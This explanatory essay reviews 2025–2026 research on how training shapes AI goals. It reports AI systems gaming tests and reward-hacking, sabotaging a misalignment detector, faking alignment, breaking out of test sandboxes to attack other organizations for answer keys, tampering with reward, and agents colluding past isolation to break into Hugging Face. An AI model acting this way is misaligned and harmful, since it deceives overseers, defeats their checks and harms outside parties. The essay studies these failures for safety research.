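Language models allow a closer comparison with people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on a small, specialized set of examples. In each example, a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Some praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers.

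Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not change this way in the original tests either. In those examples, the assistant wasn't deceiving anyone.

A later study qualified the second control. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found that it did misbehave when the test questions contained cues from its training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate rose sharply when the researchers told the models to write each answer as a piece of text inside a Python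 program:

| Insecure code in the mixture | Bad answers from GPT-4o | Bad answers from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be a topic unrelated to code, such as fish. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the set, contained poison. The model then responded harmlessly every time to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

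The evolution analogy gives no particular reason to expect these results. It suggests that training may give a model goals that differ from what it rewarded, but not that a model trained to write bad code will praise Nazis. It gives even less reason to expect that the user's reason for wanting the code will matter, because natural selection has no counterpart to such a reason.

The human learning analogy seems to do better because people's motives affect what they become, but this explanation comes after the fact. A locksmith who teaches apprentices to pick locks is in no danger of becoming a burglar. Yet plenty of people cut corners at work and are kind at home, and a builder who hides faulty wiring rarely adopts fascist views. If the models had stayed decent outside programming, defenders of the analogy could have cited that builder instead. Because the analogy would have fitted either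 result, it gets little credit for fitting the one that occurred.

Misbehaviour that appears only in response to certain cues is also easy to fit, in hindsight, to shard theory's picture of values, in which context activates particular values. But nobody would have learned from watching people that a formatting instruction could trigger such misbehaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues discuss a third explanation, which uses neither analogy. Narrow training may change which persona the model adopts. While learning to predict human writing, a language model learns how different kinds of people write, including malicious ones. A malicious assistant would write code that secretly harms its user, so training a model to write such code may also make the rest of a malicious assistant's behavior more likely. This effect would depend on how language models turn what they read into what they do, and Byrnes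 thinks nothing in the brain resembles that process.

### Permission to cheat

Betley's models copied bad examples that the researchers wrote. Anthropic studied what happens when a model discovers bad behaviour through its rewards. One such behaviour is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass when the program doesn't work.

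In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in the programming environments they used for real models. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the results. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be well aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

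The researchers then changed only the instructions the model saw during training. The model became much more misaligned when the instructions strictly forbade reward hacking. When they allowed it, the model still cheated but was far less likely to lie or sabotage in other settings. Anthropic now gives this kind of permission when training its Claude models and calls it inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, and its misalignment scores rose as the cheating began. The scores didn't rise in the other runs. When given permission to cheat, the model did so but scored about as well on alignment as one that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable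 benefit from permission in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that permission can hide bad behaviour without removing it, and that instructions resembling the permission, or even contradicting it, can bring the behaviour back.

This experiment comes closest to separating the analogies. The model cheated in the same ways for the same rewards, but its character depended on whether someone had told it that cheating was allowed. Natural selection has no equivalent of permission. If cheating helps an animal reproduce, the genes behind it spread, so people who reason from evolution had no reason to expect permission to matter. Those who reason from human learning could have predicted the result, because a girl who bluffs in a card game that allows bluffing doesn't become a liar.

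The result also suggests that developers have more control than the pessimists' argument implies. Even if a loss function depends only on observable behaviour, as Yudkowsky stresses, developers can change what a model learns from a rewarded behaviour by changing the context in which it occurs.

Jose and Stastny's second experiment is hard to reconcile with describing the model as if it were a child with a muddled conscience, as the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop did when it explained that the instructions had "confused its sense of right and wrong". They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained the model on them before it had any opportunity to cheat. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents,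 with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A person with a settled belief that something is harmless should be at least as safe as one who merely reads a line of permission.

Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, models that later learned to cheat did adopt those opinions. In the first case, the model already associated cheating with bad character, and the documents may have strengthened that link by often mentioning the two together.

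### A good upbringing followed by bad rewards

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came close to testing upbringing directly. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They included the cheese rule because the original model had no such preference, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on examples of following them, and finally with rewards from a judge. By the end, the model nearly always chose the cheeses the constitution favoured.

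Then they rewarded it for breaking the rules. One experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The model with the constitution reached 60% in the same time, and after 120 steps the two were about equally bad. Continuing to reward it for following the constitution on other questions slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the delay didn't come from having learned that rule.

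In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of tasks, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat, but they kept some of what they had learned before. They still cheated less than the original model on simple written tasks that didn't resemble the training, and their lying had hardly increased after the first experiment.

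Pope's example of the dog-lover suggests that values acquired early should last, and his example of the man who refuses to stimulate his own reward circuitry suggests that people protect their values. But later training quickly overrode what the model had learned early on. One plausible reason is that the man can avoid the stimulation, while a model can't leave its own training, and whenever it gives a harmful answer, the reward makes another more likely. The evolution analogy fits this result slightly better, because someone who thinks of training as selection would expect traits to follow the current selection pressure, whatever came before.

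Yet the way the model broke its rules looks very human, because people with principles also look for excuses when tempted. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that its rules didn't apply to the request. The original model, after the same bad rewards, did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. But the model may resemble principled people because it has read about them, and the resemblance didn't help predict whether its principles would hold. Khursheed and colleagues also found little difference between versions of the constitution with and without reasons, though someone reasoning from children might have expected rules with reasons to hold up better.

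### Models that pursue the grade

Recent experiments suggest that some language models pursue something very close to the training signal itself. People who rely on either analogy have usually assumed that trained systems wouldn't do this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure this. They made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. In the first set, the graders of AI systems prefer one style of programming, and the company's leaders prefer another. In the second set, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the first style:

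grader gap = rate when graders prefer the style − rate when the leaders prefer it

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favour. A model influenced by neither party would have a gap of about zero.

The researchers measured the gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and it tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set the company's leaders against users instead, the gap stayed much closer to zero. In gpt-oss-120b, the gap for one style rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained the model to reward hack. In a test of honesty, the late version of the o3 model was much more likely than the early one to keep or break a promise according to what it believed graders rewarded.

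System cards, which are developers' own reports on released models, mention related signs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly keeps track of whether its environment can be exploited for reward, and that this can affect what it does. These findings are only indirect evidence, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

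In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus in 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version before this training never made an unauthorized attack. But the trained model seemed well aligned in tests with no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

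Neither human precedent would lead us to expect a system so focused on its score. Pope's account of learning explains this behavior better than his examples do. Children rarely think about their reward circuitry, but a language model can reason about its grader and may get higher scores when it does. On Pope's account, reward would then strengthen that reasoning. This explanation also came after the fact, but it can be tested. It predicts that models will become less focused on grades if they can't easily infer how developers grade them.

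The result doesn't clearly support pessimists either. The model was dangerous because it sought exactly the kind of thing that training had rewarded, not because it had acquired an alien goal with no visible connection to its training. The result also differs from Anthropic's November 2025 finding that a model that had learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research. Since similar training can produce such different characters, general forecasts about trained goals deserve caution.

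### What motivated the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

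Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they got their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

This fits the experiments on reward-seeking well, but it also fits both analogies, so it is hard to use as evidence for either. A pessimist can argue that OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' abilities and got agents that aimed to pass the test, while an optimist can argue that aiming to pass a test is clearly related to what training rewards.

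Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A supporter of the evolution analogy could point out that animals make sacrifices for close relatives, and that many of these agents were practically copies of one another. A supporter of the human learning analogy could say that people who grow up among others learn to be good team members, and that the agents had read a great deal about teamwork. Both would also have found an explanation if every agent had looked after only itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online discussion of the report, draws attention to an agent that refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious. Its refusal shows that the agents didn't all reason alike, but it doesn't explain why they differed.

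Nobody has yet established what in the agents' training led to the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Qi and colleagues think reward hacking in training is a plausible cause, because their model attacked outside systems in simulations of the incident and its earlier version did not. In METR's own limited inquiry, three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

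Analogies are more useful when people derive predictions from them before they see the results. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) does this by taking hypotheses about when models will cheat from criminological theories about when people commit crimes. The study doesn't claim that machines are offenders, and its hypotheses could turn out to be false.

AI models also misbehave in ways that have little to do with scores. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies of advanced models from several developers. The behaviours included sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying the labels used to monitor other AIs and coaching whistleblowers. A single account of how training affects goals is unlikely to explain all of these.

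### Repairing faults by repeated experiment

Other results from 2026 favour the optimists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods and building on one another's results. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

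They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never worked on, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores on the ten faults.

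The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the agents could try roughly 150 methods and the people could not revise theirs.

Neither natural selection nor childhood allows this kind of repeated experiment. Developers' ability to run such experiments supports the part of Belrose and Pope's argument that depends on AIs being *unlike* children, because no parent can raise the same child 150 times and keep the best result. That ability matters more here than any similarity between brains and networks.

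However, most of the models under repair were small, and the agents could only work on faults that someone already knew how to measure. Improving a model on a single test didn't generalize, much as training with the coin in one place didn't in CoinRun. The tests also depend on people. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers rely on human judgment at every stage of alignment training, and that the people judging are biased, short of time and often unable to check expert work. A model that aims only for good grades could score very well on these tests and look repaired, and the researchers would learn otherwise only when it believed that nobody was grading it.

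The agents also showed a version of one of the faults they were correcting. Chen and colleagues excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) because the agents had cheated. Some had built training data to imitate the tests, and others had resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.
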